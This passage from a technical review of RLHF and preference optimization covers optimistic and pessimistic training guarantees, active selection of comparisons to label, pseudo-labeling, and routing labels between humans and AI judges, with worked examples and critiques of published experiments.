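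In their experiments, Liu, Lu and colleagues used the dataset's preferred responses as the baseline, so they tested a different term from the one in XPO and SELM. They trained two models of about 7 billion parameters each, one based on Mistral and one on Gemma, with $\eta = 0.005$. With GPT-4 as the judge on 150 held-out prompts, RPO's answers beat DPO's 56 percent of the time for the Mistral model and 54 percent for the Gemma model. The standard error at that sample size is about 4 points, so either lead could be chance.

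On AlpacaEval 2, RPO raised the length-controlled win rate from 21.15% to 23.28% for the Mistral model, but only from 15.36% to 15.51% for the Gemma model. Both models scored slightly higher on MT-Bench. During training, RPO kept the log probability of preferred responses much higher than DPO did. Liu, Lu and colleagues take this as evidence of less overoptimization, but RPO's added term directly rewards a higher log probability for those responses.

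### Why the guarantees differ

XPO's guarantee holds for general policy classes. The pessimistic version needs a further condition, because swapping the maximization and minimization in a max-min problem can change its solution. The solution stays the same if the class of rewards is convex, meaning it contains every weighted average of any two of its members. Linear rewards satisfy this condition, but neural networks of a fixed size generally do not.

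Huang and colleagues prove that DPO+SFT can fail without convexity. They use the earlier four-response example and allow only two reward functions, each of which treats a different rare response as the good one. If neither rare response appears in the data, the labels can't distinguish the two functions. Neither can the added term, because the reference policy gives both rare responses the same probability. Training may therefore return the policy for the wrong function, whatever the value of $\alpha$.

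With the earlier numbers ($n = 100$ and $\beta = 0.1$), that policy has an average true reward of 0.20. The original max-min problem has a much better solution, which treats each rare response as worth 0.5 because it must do well under both functions. This solution gives the safe response a probability of 97 percent and has an average true reward of 0.50. It is also the best policy for the average of the two functions. If the class contained that average, the pessimistic loss would select it, because its $J^*$ is 0.18, compared with 0.27 for the other two. A large network may be able to represent such averages approximately, so the proof shows that failure is possible but not how common it is.

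The two proofs part over what they need from the fitted reward. Let $r^*$ be the true reward, $\hat r$ the fitted one, $\hat\pi$ the best policy for $\hat r$, and $J(r,\pi)$ the regularized reward of a policy $\pi$ under $r$. Leaving aside small differences in how well the rewards fit the labels, the proofs need

$$\text{optimistic:}\;\; J^*(\hat r) \ge J^*(r^*), \qquad\qquad \text{pessimistic:}\;\; J(\hat r, \hat\pi) \le J(r^*, \hat\pi).$$

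The optimistic inequality holds because the true reward was among the candidates, so a fit that favors high values can't end up with a reward of lower value than the true one. The shortfall of $\hat\pi$ is then at most $J(\hat r,\hat\pi) - J(r^*,\hat\pi)$, the error on the new policy's responses. Online training collects labels on those responses, so large errors can't persist for many rounds. Xie and colleagues make the same comparison directly between policies, and their proof doesn't swap a maximum and a minimum.

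The pessimistic proof requires a fitted reward $\hat r$ that does not overrate $\hat\pi$, the policy that training returns. Comparing $\hat r$ with $r^*$ in the loss gives only $J^*(\hat r) \le J^*(r^*)$, where each reward has its own best policy, so it puts no lower limit on the true reward of $\hat\pi$. The required inequality holds if $\hat r$ and $\hat\pi$ form a saddle point, in which $\hat r$ is the worst reward for $\hat\pi$ and $\hat\pi$ is the best policy for $\hat r$. Mei and colleagues use the convexity that linear rewards provide to prove that VPO finds such a point. In the four-response example there is no saddle point, because the wrong policy's average reward is 0.80 under the wrong function and 0.20 under the true one.

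### Exploring during training and releasing a cautious policy

Developers can collect comparisons with a policy that explores, then use those labels in a cautious final round of training to produce a different policy for release.

In the first example, pessimism chose response A (1.0 ± 0.1) and optimism chose B (0.8 ± 0.6). If optimistic training stops too early, the released policy may still favor B without good evidence. In a combined loop, the exploring policy would generate B, and labelers would compare it with A. Assuming A's reward is known, about 170 labels would reduce B's standard deviation to 0.15. If B's estimate rises to 1.3, its pessimistic value is 1.15 and the released policy switches to B, but if the estimate falls to 0.7, the policy stays with A.

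Exploration would also break the tie that makes DPO+SFT fail in the four-response example. About 60 comparisons between a rare response and the safe one would usually be enough to show which reward function is right. The reference policy produces such a pair only about once in 100 comparisons, but an exploring policy could produce one every time.

*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) uses both optimism and pessimism in one framework, with algorithms for offline, online and hybrid training. Hybrid training starts from a fixed dataset and adds online comparisons. For pessimism, the framework subtracts an uncertainty penalty from the estimated reward. Liu, Lu and colleagues criticize this penalty as limited to linear rewards and hard to implement for language models. Practical versions of the algorithms outperformed DPO and RSO, a method based on rejection sampling.

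When an online version outperforms an offline method, the comparison does not show how much of the gain comes from exploration and how much from new labels. Xie and colleagues classify the framework's exploration as passive and note that its guarantee still depends on how well the reference policy covers good responses. Huang and colleagues note that single-policy guarantees are straightforward to obtain in the hybrid setting, but online feedback is not always available.

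The likelihood term could be used in a simple loop of this kind, with a plus sign while collecting comparisons and a minus sign in the final round. Neither the VPO nor the RPO experiments tested this loop, and Liu, Lu and colleagues leave combining RPO with exploratory data collection to future work. The XPO experiment came closer by phasing out its bonus, but it did not reverse the sign.

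## Choosing which pair of responses to compare

A query rule selects which of the responses already generated a labeler should compare, whereas an exploration bonus changes the responses that the policy generates. Generating more responses takes only computation, while labeling a pair may take an expert's time, so it can make sense to sample 16 responses to a prompt and request one comparison. Sixteen responses form 120 pairs, and labeling most of them would improve the reward model very little.

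### Entropy, variance and information gain

Suppose each of $K$ reward models predicts a probability $p_k$ that the labeler will choose the first response of a pair, and $\bar p$ is the average prediction. The simplest rule, known as uncertainty sampling, queries the pair with the highest predictive entropy,

$$h(\bar p) = -\bar p \log_2 \bar p - (1-\bar p)\log_2(1-\bar p).$$

Entropy reaches its maximum of 1 bit at $\bar p = 0.5$, so this rule always queries the closest call.

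The average prediction of several reward models can be close to 0.5 for two reasons. Suppose four models give probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 that labelers prefer the first response in one pair, and all four give 0.5 for another pair. The average for both pairs is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit. The models disagree about which response is better in the first pair, so a label is evidence for one side or the other. They agree that labelers would split evenly on the second pair, so if they are right, the label is random and they learn nothing from it.

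Two other scores distinguish these cases. One is the variance of the predictions, and the other is the information gain, which subtracts the average entropy of the individual predictions from the entropy of their average:

$$V = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(p_k-\bar p)^2, \qquad I = h(\bar p) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} h(p_k).$$

The four predictions for the first pair have a variance of 0.16. Each has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the information gain is about 0.53 bits. For the second pair, the variance and the information gain are both zero.

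Pairs of the second kind are common because a model often gives the same answer twice in different words. Asghari and colleagues give an example in which the prompt asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. Among 16 sampled responses, the pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral." A good reward model should predict an even split between "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", so a rule based on entropy would tend to select that pair.

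The next table applies the three scores to responses A (1.0 ± 0.1), B (0.8 ± 0.6) and C (0.2 ± 0.1) from the first example, assuming independent, normally distributed errors.

| Pair | Chance that the labeler picks the first | Entropy (bits) | Variance | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 55% | 0.99 | 0.019 | 0.06 |
| B and C | 64% | 0.95 | 0.017 | 0.05 |
| A and C | 69% | 0.89 | 0.0009 | 0.003 |

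Comparing A with C has only slightly lower entropy than comparing the other pairs, because labelers would often choose C by chance. But the reward model's estimate of the gap between A and C is already precise, so a label for that pair would provide only about a twentieth of the information that a label for A and B would.

Variance and information gain usually rank pairs similarly. For small disagreements, the information gain is roughly proportional to $V/\big(\bar p(1-\bar p)\big)$, so the two scores differ most when one response is the clear favorite. If half the models predict 0.99 and half predict 0.95, the variance is 0.0004, the same as if they predicted 0.52 and 0.48, but the information gain is about nine times as large.

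### Optimal experimental design

With a linear reward, a formula can replace the ensemble. For a pair of responses with feature vectors $f_1$ and $f_2$, let $z = f_1 - f_2$. The uncertainty of the estimated reward gap is the linear confidence width $u(z) = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}$, where $H$ is the same matrix as before. The field of optimal experimental design, which studies which measurements to take when only a few are possible, offers two ways to choose comparisons. A G-optimal design makes the largest width of any pair as small as possible. A D-optimal design makes the determinant of $H$ as large as possible, which shrinks the volume of the region of plausible reward parameters. Adding one comparison multiplies the determinant by $1 + w\,u(z)^2$, where $w$ is the slope of the logistic function at the predicted gap. The D-optimal choice for the next label is therefore the pair with the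 largest $w\,u(z)^2$, which favors pairs with a large width but discounts those where one response is strongly predicted to win.

Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, choose the prompt as well as the two responses. Their algorithm, APO, queries the combination with the largest width $u(z)$. They prove that its shortfall on the worst prompt after $T$ labels shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$, multiplied by a factor that can grow exponentially with the range of rewards.

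They also construct a case in which choosing prompts at random fails. Each of $N$ prompts has two responses, and on all but one prompt the responses differ in the same feature. The exceptional prompt also involves a second feature. If labelers see far fewer than $N$ prompts, they will probably never see the exceptional one, and the fitted reward will then be wrong on it. With 10,000 prompts and 100 labels, this happens at least 98 percent of the time. The loss is 9.2 units of reward on that prompt but less than 0.001 averaged over all 10,000, so whether random choice fails depends on which loss is measured. APO would query the exceptional prompt with its first or second label, because one label on an ordinary prompt reduces the uncertainty about every other ordinary prompt.

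Das and colleagues first fine-tuned GPT-2 to continue film reviews in a positive tone, using a sentiment classifier to supply the preferences. A reward model trained on the 5 percent of comparisons that APO selected was more accurate than one trained on a random 40 percent. They then trained Gemma-2b on the Anthropic helpful and harmless dataset, which contains human comparisons of assistant answers. In both experiments, the final policy from APO's selections beat the one from random selections 60 to 40.

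The design of the second experiment favored careful selection. Das and colleagues built its training set of 8,000 comparisons mostly from pairs of responses with similar rewards, and only 1,000 pairs had a reward gap above 3. They explain that such a set highlights the importance of careful selection. The reward model used to calculate these gaps also scored the final responses.

### Width and the size of the gap

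A wide error bar does not always justify a query. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, point out that G-optimal and D-optimal designs concentrate on how wide a confidence interval is and ignore where it lies. If the whole interval is above zero, the first response is almost certainly better, and narrowing the interval would not change the ranking. Their greedy rule queries the pair with the largest

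$$c\,u(z) - |\hat\theta^\top z|,$$

where $\hat\theta^\top z$ is the estimated reward gap and $c$ scales the width to a confidence interval. The score is positive only if the interval includes zero. It measures how much the interval must shrink before the order is clear.

Three hypothetical pairs show how much the choice of rule matters.

| Pair | Estimated gap | Interval half-width | Half-width minus gap |
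|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.05 |

A rule based on width alone selects pair 1, whose order is already clear. Entropy at the estimated gap is highest for pair 3, which is nearly a tie, but its order is also known. The greedy rule selects pair 2, the only pair whose order is still uncertain.

Zhao and Jun prove that the greedy rule can need far fewer labels than a rule based on width. Suppose there are $d$ pairs that share no features, and all have a reward gap of 1 except one, whose gap is $\epsilon$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the rule based on width needs $d/\epsilon^2$ labels to rank every pair correctly, because it labels all pairs about equally often, while the greedy rule needs $d + 1/\epsilon^2$. For 100 pairs and $\epsilon = 0.1$, that is 10,000 labels against 200.

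Half of those 200 labels go to one pair of nearly equal responses, for which labelers pick the better one only 52.5 percent of the time. A policy that chooses the worse response loses 0.1 in reward. The greedy rule is efficient at ranking every pair, which is harder than finding good responses. Zhao and Jun defend ranking every pair as a goal, arguing that a reward model should capture the relative quality of all responses, including those below the best. They leave open how the accuracy of a reward model affects the language model trained with it.

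A test of the greedy rule on the same Anthropic dataset used the recorded choices of human labelers and a linear reward on top of a frozen Gemma 2 model, with queries in batches of 50 and 50 runs for each method. The greedy rule was consistently more accurate than random selection, uncertainty sampling, D-optimal design and APO's rule. D-optimal design did well early and then improved little, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and nearly caught up. When the reward models chose the best of eight new responses, two larger reward models used as judges also favored the greedy rule, although some confidence intervals included zero.

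A simulation by Zhao and Jun shows how uncertainty sampling can fail. Of 100 artificial pairs, 40 were close calls that all differed along nearly the same direction. Uncertainty sampling used its labels on these, so the error bars in other directions stayed wide. By the end, it had established the order of far fewer pairs than the other rules, including random selection.

### Looking for the best response

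Thompson sampling is designed to find the best response, whereas methods based on variance, information gain or confidence width are designed to learn the reward. It draws one reward function at random from those that fit the data, for example by picking an ensemble member, and takes the response that this function scores highest. Double Thompson sampling repeats the draw to choose the second response in the pair. In the example with A, B and C, each draw picks A about 63 percent of the time and B about 37 percent. The two draws therefore pair A with B in about 47 percent of attempts and pick the same response twice in the rest. They almost never pick C, because no plausible reward function scores it highest.

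In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) combine the aims of finding strong responses and reducing uncertainty. They choose the first response by Thompson sampling, then rate each possible opponent by a weighted average of two scores. One is higher for stronger opponents, and the other is the variance of the predicted result against the first response. They estimate uncertainty with a normal approximation for the weights of the reward model's last layer, about 512 parameters. Weighting the two scores equally needed the fewest queries on a standard two-dimensional optimization problem, though that problem has little in common with text. They also report gains in fine-tuning a language model with 70 million parameters.

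Choosing the prompt can serve the same aim. Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues (2023), in *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration*, estimate the chance $f(x,y)$ that response $y$ beats a randomly drawn response to prompt $x$. With upper and lower confidence limits $\overline f$ and $\underline f$, they query the prompt that maximizes

$$\max_y \overline f(x,y) - \max_y \underline f(x,y).$$

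This is the uncertainty about how well the best response to the prompt would do. In terms of rewards, the prompt with responses A, B and C scores $1.4 - 0.9 = 0.5$. If B's estimate drops from 0.8 to 0.2, the score falls to $1.1 - 0.9 = 0.2$. B's estimate is as uncertain as before, but B is now unlikely to be the best response, so a label on it would be less useful.

The labeler then compares the response that has the highest upper limit with a random response. In the theoretical version, the final policy picks the response with the highest lower limit, so the algorithm is optimistic when collecting data but pessimistic in its final policy. Das and colleagues object to choosing the second response at random, because if random responses are usually poor, the first response nearly always wins and the label carries little information. They also criticize the proof's assumption that $f$ and the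 reward belong to the same class of functions, which generally does not hold under the Bradley-Terry model.

For language models, Mehta and colleagues use dropout to estimate the confidence limits and train the policy with DPO. They compared their rule with uniform selection on four datasets, using GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3-8B. GPT-4o-mini supplied the labels and GPT-4o judged the results. Their rule did better, mainly late in training, with relative gains of up to about 13 percent. However, Mehta and colleagues call the results "somewhat noisy" and could run only a few random seeds. One dataset contained quiz questions for which an empty answer was preferable to a wrong one. With their rule, the model learned to abstain more often when it would have been wrong, although it still rarely abstained.

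### Ten times fewer labels

Asghari and colleagues report the largest reduction in the number of labels needed. They started from a supervised fine-tuned Gemma model with 9 billion parameters and used up to 200,000 different prompts in batches of 64. For each prompt, they generated 16 responses and had the labeler compare the pair whose predicted result varied most across the 100 reward heads. They updated both the reward model and the policy after each batch.

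The measure of success was the average chance that the trained model's answer would beat the starting model's on 1,000 held-out prompts. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the full system matched offline training on 200,000, a more than tenfold reduction. According to Asghari and colleagues, earlier work on active exploration reported two- to fivefold reductions, with a narrower range of prompts.

The factor of ten includes more than pair selection. Asghari and colleagues compared four procedures:

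| Procedure | Who writes the responses | Pair sent to the labeler |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting model | Random |
| Periodic | A policy retrained from scratch every 25,600 labels | Random |
| Online | The current policy, updated every 64 labels | Random pair out of 16 |
| Information-directed | The current policy, updated every 64 labels | Pair with the highest variance out of 16 |

The difference between offline and online training shows the benefit of fresh responses and frequent updates. The difference between the last two procedures comes almost entirely from pair selection. Those two also use different reward heads, one linear and one a small neural network, but the network did not improve the other procedures. Asghari and colleagues plot all four win rates and conclude that online updating and uncertainty-guided exploration each bring very large gains. They report the tenfold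 saving only for the complete system, so it cannot be credited to the query rule alone.

For each pair of responses, the online policy update raises the probability of one response in proportion to $p - \frac{1}{2}$, where $p$ is its predicted chance of winning, and lowers the other's by the same amount. Online methods of this kind improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented the collapse by adding a small positive constant, which they call an "affirmative nudge", to every update. Lowering the learning rate or returning to an earlier version of the policy also prevented it but gave worse results.

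They also tried updating the policy directly on the labels, without a reward model, as online DPO does. This improved somewhat on offline training but fell well short of their online method. The separate reward model makes each label more useful, because the policy can also train on pairs that nobody labeled. In every batch, the reward model ranks 16 responses to each prompt and the policy trains on the highest and lowest, then both do the same for 64 new prompts.

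The best-known figure from this work, a thousandfold saving in which the full system would need 1 million labels to match offline training with 1 billion, is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted the curve $w(n) = 1 - \frac{1}{2}(n/a)^{-b}$ to the win rate after $n$ labels, with separate constants $a$ and $b$ for each procedure, and extended both curves. A billion labels is 5,000 times as many as the experiment's 200,000. For the saving to grow from tenfold at 20,000 labels to a thousandfold at 1 million, the exponent $b$ must be about 2.2 times as large for the full system as for offline training. If the true ratio were 1.8, the projected saving would be about 230-fold.

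The same simulator, a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro that Google had trained on real human feedback, produced all the labels and judged the results. The experiment therefore shows that the full system quickly learns this simulator's preferences, including any mistaken ones. If the policy found a style that the simulator overrates, the win rate would rise. The penalty on changing the policy offers limited protection against this, since it keeps the policy close to a moving average of its own recent versions instead of the fixed starting model. The simulator also sampled its labels from the Bradley-Terry model, so they fit that model's assumptions exactly, which human labels would not.

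Asghari and colleagues did not intend to give enough detail to reproduce the results. The system also saves only on labels, because it generates far more responses per label than offline training does.

### Pairs that inform and pairs that train

In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), an ETH Zurich group found that several established query rules increased the amount of labeling needed. For each prompt, 30 open-weight language models wrote answers, and a query rule picked two of them. A large language model served as the labeler, grading answers for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following. The group then used the resulting comparisons to train an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, a reward model.

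Their rules use an upper and a lower limit for each response's reward. The most favorable estimate of the chance that $y_1$ beats $y_2$ combines the upper limit for $y_1$ with the lower limit for $y_2$, and the least favorable one does the reverse:

$$\overline p = \sigma(\overline r_1 - \underline r_2), \qquad \underline p = \sigma(\underline r_1 - \overline r_2).$$

InfoMax queries the pair with the largest $\overline p - \underline p$. MaxMinLCB picks the response whose smallest $\underline p$ against any other response is largest, then pairs it with the opponent that gives this smallest value. Melikidze and colleagues propose two more rules, intended to select pairs that differ widely in quality. DeltaUCB queries the pair with the largest $\overline p$. Double reverse Thompson sampling (DRTS) draws two random reward functions and pairs the best response under one with the worst under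 the other.

The table shows the improvement over the starting model in percentage points. The first column of results averages four benchmarks for the DPO-trained model, and the second gives the reward model's score on RewardBench 2.

| Rule | DPO-trained model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| InfoMax | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| MaxMinLCB | 1.6 | 23.0 |
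| DRTS | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 12.0 | 33.9 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences of at least 0.8 points in the first column and 2 points in the second as significant. By that standard, random selection beat all three established rules for training with DPO. For the reward model, it beat two of them and tied with InfoMax. The new rules beat random selection in both columns. DPO also produced better models from 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons chosen by the new rules than from 60,000 chosen at random. More than half of DRTS's average lead over random selection came from one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2.

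The results make sense because DPO uses each pair both as information about the reward and as a training example for the policy. Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB found good responses, but they often compared two strong answers, and DPO learns little from raising one strong answer above another. A strong answer paired with a weak one gives a clearer training signal, even when the label is almost certain in advance and so carries few bits of information. One simple rule used no labels and always treated the answer of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model as better than that of a 0.6-billion-parameter one. It produced the best DPO-trained model, with a gain of 13.7 points, but the reward model gained only 10.

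Asghari and colleagues avoid much of this conflict. In their system, the policy learns partly from pairs that the reward model ranks far apart, so the system can choose the labeled pair for how informative it is. This may explain why a rule similar to InfoMax helped there but did harm in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. The two rules also measure uncertainty differently. InfoMax adds the uncertainties of the two responses' rewards, which can overstate the uncertainty of the gap between them. When ensemble members' scores for a prompt differ only by a constant shift, InfoMax's error bars are wide even though the variance of the predicted preference is zero.

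The training loss also changes the ranking of the rules. Random selection and double Thompson sampling did much better with IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO, than with DPO itself, although they needed large datasets. DRTS and DeltaUCB stayed among the best under all three losses.

### When random selection does as well

Random selection has been a strong baseline since the early experiments. Cercola and colleagues recount that Christiano and colleagues, in their original 2017 work on deep reinforcement learning from human preferences, queried the comparisons on which an ensemble disagreed most. Christiano and colleagues noted that this even reduced performance on some tasks. The three rules that Gleave and Irving later tested on summaries did no better than random selection.

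Selection can also work poorly when pairs are chosen in batches. Labelers work in parallel, so developers usually choose many pairs before any label comes back. The practical version of APO computes all widths once per batch and takes the pairs with the largest ones. If 50 pairs are nearly identical, it may choose all 50, even though labeling the first would make the others much less useful. Random selection does not concentrate on one kind of pair in this way. In APO's experiment on the Anthropic dataset, the same number of labels gave higher accuracy when Das and colleagues updated the model in 20 rounds instead of 5.

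Random selection also preserves variety. Melikidze and colleagues suggest that this is why it worked well for training reward models, where variety seems to matter more than a large difference in quality between the two responses. Their Qwen rule, which compared the same two models on every prompt, gave the least variety, and the reward model trained on its pairs was by far the worst.

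## Deciding when a label must come from a human

Query rules pick which comparisons to label, but a person still labels every comparison picked. Developers can save more human work by also deciding, for each comparison, whether to ask a person. If they don't ask, they can skip the comparison, use the model's own prediction as the label or get a label from another model. If they do ask, they may be able to choose among labelers who differ in skill and price.

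### Skipping comparisons whose outcome is nearly known

Ji, He and Gu (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, propose a theoretical algorithm and a practical one. The theoretical algorithm, APPO, assumes that the reward is linear in $d$ known features. Each round has three steps:

1. Draw one response to the prompt at random, and choose as its opponent the response with the highest optimistic lead over it. This lead is the estimated reward gap plus $c$ times the linear confidence width.
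2. Compare the width for this pair with a threshold $\Gamma$.
3. If the width is at most $\Gamma$, use the chosen response without asking anyone. Otherwise, replace it with a sample from the current policy, ask a labeler to compare the two responses, and update the reward estimate and the policy.

If the threshold $\Gamma$ is low enough, the chosen response is as good as the best one in every round without a query. In these rounds, its optimistic lead exceeds its true lead by at most $2c\Gamma$ and is at least as large as the best response's true lead, so it falls short of the best response by at most $2c\Gamma$. Let $\Delta$ be the smallest shortfall of any response that isn't the best for its prompt. If $2c\Gamma < \Delta$, the chosen response's shortfall must be zero.

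The number of queries is also limited, because labeling pairs with large widths narrows the remaining widths until no pair exceeds the threshold. Ignoring logarithms, Ji and colleagues bound the number of queries by $d^2/\Delta^2$ and the total shortfall by $d^2/\Delta$, however many rounds there are.

This guarantees that the queries eventually stop, but it allows an enormous number of them for a language model. Ji and colleagues give the smallest reward gap, $\Delta$, in the UltraFeedback dataset as 0.5 on a scale of 0 to 10, which is 0.05 on the theorem's scale of 0 to 1. With 4,096 features, $d^2/\Delta^2$ is then about 6.7 billion. Setting the threshold also requires knowing $\Delta$, and they suggest a grid search when it is unknown.

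### Using the model's own label

The practical version, ADPO, replaces the width with the gap between DPO's two implicit rewards. If the gap is at most $\gamma$, ADPO queries a label. If the gap is larger, ADPO assigns a pseudo-label, which marks the response the model already favors as the winner. It then trains on both kinds of labels with the DPO loss. In the main experiment $\gamma$ was 1.3, so ADPO used a pseudo-label whenever the model gave one response at least a 79 percent chance of winning.

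A pair of responses can have a large estimated gap and still have a large width. If the estimated gap is 3 but the error bar extends 4 in either direction, either response could be better. APPO would request a human label for such a pair if its threshold were low enough, while ADPO would label it without a human. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't carry over to ADPO.

The table gives results for a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model trained on UltraFeedback. It lists the average score on three question-answering benchmarks (ARC, TruthfulQA and HellaSwag), length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, and MT-Bench scores.

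| Method | Labels queried | Three-benchmark average | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 62,000 | 62.80 | 13.57 | 7.41 |
| Mehta and colleagues' rule | 28,000 | 63.28 | 11.89 | 6.64 |
| ADPO without pseudo-labels | 34,000 | 62.90 | not reported | not reported |
| ADPO | 16,000 | 65.88 | 12.67 | 7.20 |

ADPO used about a quarter of the labels and scored 3 points higher than DPO on the benchmark average, mostly because of a 7-point lead on TruthfulQA. It scored slightly lower on the two tests of open-ended answers. On a second model, based on Gemma, it used 3,652 of 6,751 labels and beat DPO on the benchmark average and MT-Bench.

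The query rule accounts for only part of the saving in labels. Without pseudo-labels, ADPO needed 34,000 labels to match DPO. But plain DPO could also have done without almost half of the dataset. In the first version of Ji, He and Gu's paper (2024), a DPO run stopped after 35,700 labels averaged 58.60 over six benchmarks, compared with 58.66 after all 62,000. The rest of the saving comes from the pseudo-labels, which also make the model more confident and so reduce later queries.

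In the first version, ADPO scored lower than DPO on three of the six benchmarks, and the 2025 version reports only the other three. The largest drop was in grade-school mathematics at $\gamma = 1.0$, when the model labeled the most pairs itself. It scored 20.4, compared with 27.9 before preference training and 29.7 with DPO. At $\gamma = 1.8$, it scored 29.3. Ji and colleagues attribute the weaker results to overfitting and unstable training.

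Each ADPO query in these experiments revealed a label already stored in the dataset, so nobody had to answer it. UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that many studies may simulate feedback because human answers take time, require a user interface and vary in quality.

### Confident mistakes

Querying humans only when the model is unsure leaves its confident mistakes unchecked, and pseudo-labels make them worse. Suppose labelers would prefer a response 60 percent of the time, but the model predicts 79 percent. The average DPO update is proportional to the label frequency minus the prediction. With human labels this is −0.19, which lowers the prediction. A pseudo-label always favors the response the model prefers, so the label frequency is 1 and the difference is +0.21, which raises the prediction further. ADPO would query a human about a similar pair later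 only if training on other comparisons had made the model less confident.

Ji and colleagues found that after 950 training steps, the model had labeled 43,904 pairs itself, and 24 percent of these pseudo-labels disagreed with the dataset. The model labeled a pair only when its confidence was at least 79 percent, so if its predictions had been well calibrated, at most 21 percent of the labels would have disagreed. The model was therefore overconfident on the pairs it labeled.

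The error rate did not keep rising, however. About 15 percent of the new pseudo-labels were wrong between steps 50 and 100, 26 percent between steps 300 and 600, and 24 percent over the last 200 steps. The model made only one pass through the data, labeling each pair once. Repeated passes, or online training in which the model also writes the responses, would give its errors more chances to compound.

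*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) relies even more on machine labels. It trains a small classifier, called a probe, to label preferences using the language model's internal activations. In a small test, human judges preferred the model trained on probe labels with the IPO loss to a baseline trained on 50,000 original labels, 100 times as many as the probe method needed. But one model trained on probe labels won only 52.6 percent of comparisons against a model trained on random labels. With 250 comparisons, the standard error is about 3 points, so this test is weak evidence of how accurate the probe's labels were.

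### Routing between people and AI labelers

Another model can also replace the human labeler. In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda and colleagues (2024) trained a router that decides which comparisons go to people and which to an AI labeler. They collected human and AI labels for about 10,000 comparisons, trained reward models on different mixtures of the two, and used the results to learn to predict how well a reward model would perform given which comparisons people had labeled. The router picks the mixture with the highest predicted performance. These mixtures produced better reward models than human or AI labels alone. Prompts that raised moderate safety concerns or had moderately complex intent benefited most from human labels.

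This router predicts the performance of a whole dataset, not whether the AI labeler is right about a particular pair, so its choices depend on the benchmark used to measure performance. If the benchmark rewards an error that the AI labeler also makes, the router gets no signal that those comparisons should go to a person.

*Trust or Escalate* (2024) sends each case first to a cheap AI judge, which gives an answer and a confidence score. If the score is below a threshold, the case goes to a stronger, more expensive judge. The thresholds come with a statistical guarantee on how often the accepted answers agree with people. The cascade contains only models, though developers could add a person at the end. *Reward Model Routing in Alignment* also relies only on models, with a router that learns which of several reward models to use for each task.

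Even a valid guarantee of this kind holds only on average. If 90 percent of accepted labels match human judgments, 10,000 out of 100,000 may still differ, and all of them could concern the same kind of prompt.

How well a judge's confidence predicts its agreement with people also varies. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) had people and an AI judge decide which of two stories was more similar to a third and rate their confidence up to 5. The judge chose 5 for most samples, and on those it agreed with confident people 95 to 97 percent of the time. When it chose 4, it agreed with confident people no more often than chance. People found these cases easy, but a threshold of 4 would have accepted the judge's answers. Judging similarity is a different task from judging quality, but the result shows why developers need to check a threshold against human labels before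 relying on it.

Other methods use human labels to guide or approve the AI labeler. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), AI labelers follow nearly the same written guidelines as the human annotators and receive up to eight similar examples from a "gold" set. A small amount of human work can then guide the labeling of a large dataset, but an error in a gold example can carry over into the AI labels. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) offers a statistical test of whether a model may replace human annotators on a given task. The test compares how well the model and each individual annotator match the remaining annotators, so a model that shares the annotators' bias can pass.

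Agreement between people and models doesn't reliably show that a label is correct when they make the same mistakes. Suppose a human and an AI labeler are each wrong about 20 percent of comparisons. If their errors are independent, they agree on 68 percent of comparisons, and 6 percent of the agreed labels are wrong. If 15 percent of comparisons are ones they both get wrong, they agree on 90 percent, but 17 percent of the agreed labels are wrong. A router trained on agreement would send fewer comparisons to people in the second case, even though the labels it accepts are worse. There seems to be no published estimate of how often human and AI labelers share mistakes in preference data. Measuring this would require more reliable judgments than either can give.

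### Choosing which person to ask

Human labelers also differ from one another. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) points out that three influential RLHF projects treated all feedback as coming from one person, although annotators and researchers disagreed on 23 to 37 percent of comparisons. Its model gives each labeler (or "teacher") a price and a reliability factor $m$ that multiplies the reward gap, so a labeler with $m = 0$ chooses at random.

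In one framework, a system repeatedly chooses between acting on what it knows and asking a labeler to compare two items. For example, it might recommend conferences to a reader who values papers on applications at 8, benchmarks at 5 and theory at 1. The labelers are professors, each with a factor for how reliably their choices follow these values. A professor with a factor of 0.01 would prefer an application paper to a theory paper only 52 percent of the time, while one with a factor of 50 would almost always prefer it. The system doesn't know these values and must decide when an answer is worth forgoing a recommendation.

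Freedman and colleagues' method, Active Teacher Selection, plans several steps ahead by simulating sequences of actions and answers. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) instead picks the labeler whose next answer is expected to be most informative, without considering prices. In tests on paper recommendations and COVID-19 vaccine trials, planning beat methods that asked questions only during a fixed initial period, and choosing a specific labeler beat asking without regard to who answered. These problems had few enough possible reward functions to update the probability of each exactly, but a language model's reward function is far too complex for that.

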